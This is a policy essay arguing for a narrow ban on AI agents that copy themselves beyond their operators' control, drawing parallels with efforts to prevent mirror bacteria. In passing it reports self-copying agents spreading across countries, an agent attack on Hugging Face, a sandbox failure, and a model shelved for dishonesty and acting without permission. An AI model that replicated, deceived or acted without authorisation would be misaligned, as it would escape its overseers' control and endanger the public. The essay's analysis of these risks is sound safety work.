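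Boudry accepts much of this. He approves of Sunstein's exception for catastrophes, and writes that if the pessimists are right, not even immortality would be worth risking the collapse of civilisation. But he doubts whether they are right. He thinks that experts in machine learning know too little about what it means for a system to have goals, and that biologists and psychologists should have more influence on the debate. That complaint is reasonable for some forecasts of superintelligence, but it applies less to Müller and Szathmáry, who are biologists.

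Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about the lesson of COVID. They had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". They now argue that before the pandemic, people already knew all the conceivable routes by which new animal diseases reach humans, and could have restricted them with stricter rules. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all these routes, and expects it to be equally hard to predict which escaped AI systems would cause trouble. He is probably right, but this strengthens the case for banning the release of anything that replicates itself. Such a ban, unlike blocking dangerous variants one by one, doesn't require regulators to list them.

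Boudry endorses the proposal by Müller's group to ban releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, because a few million generations of competition could make them very harmful. He also thinks that someone will probably release such agents eventually, by accident or on purpose, and that people will need obedient AI systems to hunt them down. He disagrees with Müller's group mainly about how soon the danger will arrive.

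### The refusal to create mirror bacteria

Biologists have been trying since 2024 to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which could reproduce themselves. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next ten to 30 years.

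Early enthusiasts considered mirror life safe because it would not interact with other life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that it could therefore serve as a self-contained system for experiments. Critics later saw a danger in this isolation. If natural organisms cannot recognise or digest mirror bacteria, predators may not eat them and immune systems may not stop them. An isolated machine population could become dangerous in a similar way, because people cannot cut off its supplies if it needs nothing from them.

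The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes a warning that prominent scientists published in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. They accepted that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients, but argued that a robust enough one might still survive and even thrive outside the laboratory.

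Other groups then took up the warning. Participants at a 2025 conference signed a statement, the Spirit of Asilomar, that opposes creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to create it, but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further, recommending a precautionary global moratorium. The British research funder UKRI, by contrast, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

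Research has meanwhile continued. In February 2026, the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) noted that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees with the title's judgement. Ireland adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Near-universal agreement among experts has changed what many of them will work on, but it has not yet led to a general ban.

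Mirror molecules that do not reproduce have led to useful drugs, and scientists can keep making them. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", in a brief quoted by the United Nations University. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, see potential for more stable medicines, long-term information storage and new platforms for bioengineering. Mirror molecules could provide at least some of these benefits without living mirror cells. A ban on machine reproduction could likewise leave people free to use designs that evolved in a laboratory.

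The think tank RAND regards preventing the creation of mirror life as the only reliable defence against it. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's researchers argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable early warnings, so they see little use in rules that governments tighten as evidence comes in. RAND's *Mirror Life* adds that once one organism exists, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly.

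That last point applies even more strongly to software, because a working self-replicating agent is also the complete instructions for making another. Building a mirror bacterium would require major scientific advances and large investments, whereas almost anyone can afford to rent a server for a small self-copying agent. Biologists can therefore achieve a lot by persuading a few laboratories and funders. A similar agreement among AI companies would not cover the many people who could assemble such an agent from published parts.

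### What an AI ban would cover, and what already binds developers

In replies to Müller's group, Boudry favours firm limits on replication, as do Rana and Singh, though they would allow release under certain conditions rather than forbid it outright. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the organisation, prefers clear, narrow red lines for mirror biology to sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. A ban on self-replicating agents would need to be equally narrow.

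A law on agents that copy themselves would be better if it covered only those that can start copies on computers their operator does not control, or keep copies running after the operator has ordered them to stop. A law against any agent that starts copies would also forbid ordinary uses, such as a coding agent starting three helper copies on its owner's account that shut down when the job is finished. An inspector could test for both abilities without estimating the chance of a disaster.

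Open-weight models would be harder to cover. A published model does not copy itself, but people can build it into an agent that does, as Palisade did with Qwen models. A ban on releasing finished agents would still let anyone download a model and build such an agent. Banning the publication of every model that could be used this way would prevent this, but it would also take useful models away from many people who have no interest in replication. Regulators could instead require publishers to test how easily others could turn a model into a self-copying agent, and restrict publication above a set success rate.

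Some researchers want fewer restrictions. *Instrumental succession* recommends letting AI improve itself with humans in the loop, and avoiding unnecessary limits on how capable it becomes or how AI systems communicate with each other. A narrow ban on uncontrolled replication would allow most of this, because a company can improve an agent without letting it start copies elsewhere. The disagreement over communication is harder to resolve, because a barrier between the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, might have prevented the attack.

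Existing commitments leave most of these decisions to the developers. Companies agreed in Seoul in 2024 to set their own risk thresholds and not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below them. The agreement was voluntary, and a company could keep to it and still release a system that people living near it would consider intolerable. The EU AI Act is legally binding, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

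Companies can also change their voluntary promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes competitive sense because a pause gives rivals time to catch up. But competition is one of the main reasons companies take risks, so a promise that lapses under competition is least likely to hold when people most need it.

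OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer may still withhold a valuable product. But the reported faults were dishonesty and acting without permission, which are unrelated to reproduction. An honest, obedient agent could still start a harmful lineage if someone told it to spread. The decision also set no standard for other companies.

### Distance as a middle course

People could also let machines evolve where there are few or no people to hurt. Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to be useful on seafloors, in rainforests, in ultra-deep mines and on other planets. Distance weakens three of the four premises. Fewer people are exposed, so those who are can agree more easily. People have time to respond before harm reaches them. Continued adaptation also offers benefits that a technician could not easily provide in such places.

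If a population of robots spread one kilometre per generation, and each generation took a month, it would take about 42 years to reach a village 500 kilometres away. As long as someone was monitoring the robots and they did not learn to ride on trucks, people would have plenty of time to remove them.

The places on the list differ a great deal, and a remote site is not automatically safe. People can guard the boundary of a sealed mine, and a population of robots on the Moon would have trouble reaching Earth without a rocket. A rainforest has no such boundary, and its inhabitants, human and otherwise, would bear the damage if the robots multiplied.

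Geographical distance offers almost no protection against software. Palisade's chain of agents reached four countries in under three hours. The closest equivalent to a remote island is a group of computers with no connection to any other network. But most useful agents need to read websites, send messages or work on their customers' files, and each of these requires a connection to the outside. Even a closed environment can fail, as one did with Claude Mythos Preview.

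Robots in a sealed site have a similar weakness, because their inherited designs are computer files. If robots on the Moon sent their designs to Earth for analysis, someone with a suitable workshop could build a robot here. The operators would have to treat these files as carefully as biologists treat samples of dangerous germs. They could keep the designs at the site and send back only measurements, or remove the instructions for reproduction before sending the designs.

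Evolution in a sealed site also cannot show that the machines would be safe elsewhere. Robots that evolved in a mine may never have met a child, a dog or a parked car. Waiting is still worthwhile because the site would provide evidence about how often safeguards fail and how quickly unwanted traits spread.

### Rivals, enforcement and lost benefits

Companies often object that if they refuse to release a system, a less careful rival will go ahead. Suppose five companies each plan to release a population with a 1 per cent yearly chance of founding a lineage that nobody can remove. The total risk is 4.9 per cent a year. If one company refuses, the risk falls to 3.9 per cent, but that company gives up all its profits from the release while everyone shares the gain in safety. Few companies will accept this for long, so a lasting refusal needs rules that apply to all five.

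States have the same difficulty, but they also have a common interest, because an escaped lineage could harm the country that released it. Under the RAND strategy for mirror life that Homeland Security News Wire describes, the United States would begin by working with other scientific powers, especially China, on shared risk assessments and early norms. RAND's researchers consider secrecy infeasible and destabilising, and warn that an agreement limited to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. They also say that some people might still create mirror life because they reject the warnings, believe they could control the organism, or want it as a weapon. All three reasons could apply to self-replicating software. Shared tests could help with the first two by showing sceptics how often supposedly controlled agents escape, but they would not deter someone who wanted a weapon.

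A ban would be hard to enforce against criminals, who can run software in private, but it could still reduce the danger by reducing the number of releases. If each release had a 5 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage, cutting releases from ten a year to one would lower the yearly risk from about 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Regulators could also watch the supplies that a lineage needs. The Straits Times article on mirror life calls for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. For agents, cloud companies could check who rents powerful processors and investigate accounts that nobody seems to be in charge of. These checks would miss agents running on stolen machines, but they would remove the easiest way for a lineage to grow.

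Lost benefits are a more serious objection if machines could save many lives. Even then, to justify a release, a developer would have to identify a benefit that requires the machines to reproduce outside people's control, rather than merely to evolve. Suppose an evolving population would discover a drug that saves 10,000 people a year. If the discovery were delayed by five years, 50,000 people would die whom the drug would have saved, and those who ordered the delay should answer for those deaths. But the population could look for the drug inside a sealed laboratory, and people could then release the drug without the machines.

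Defence is the strongest candidate for such a benefit. If self-sustaining lineages were already loose, refusing to build anything that adapts quickly could leave people worse off. Boudry expects obedient AI systems to provide this defence. They would need to improve as fast as the agents they hunted, but they would not have to copy themselves without permission. Their operators could breed improved versions on guarded computers and decide how many to deploy. If these systems could also reproduce on machines that nobody controlled, a design mistake would leave people with a second population to hunt.
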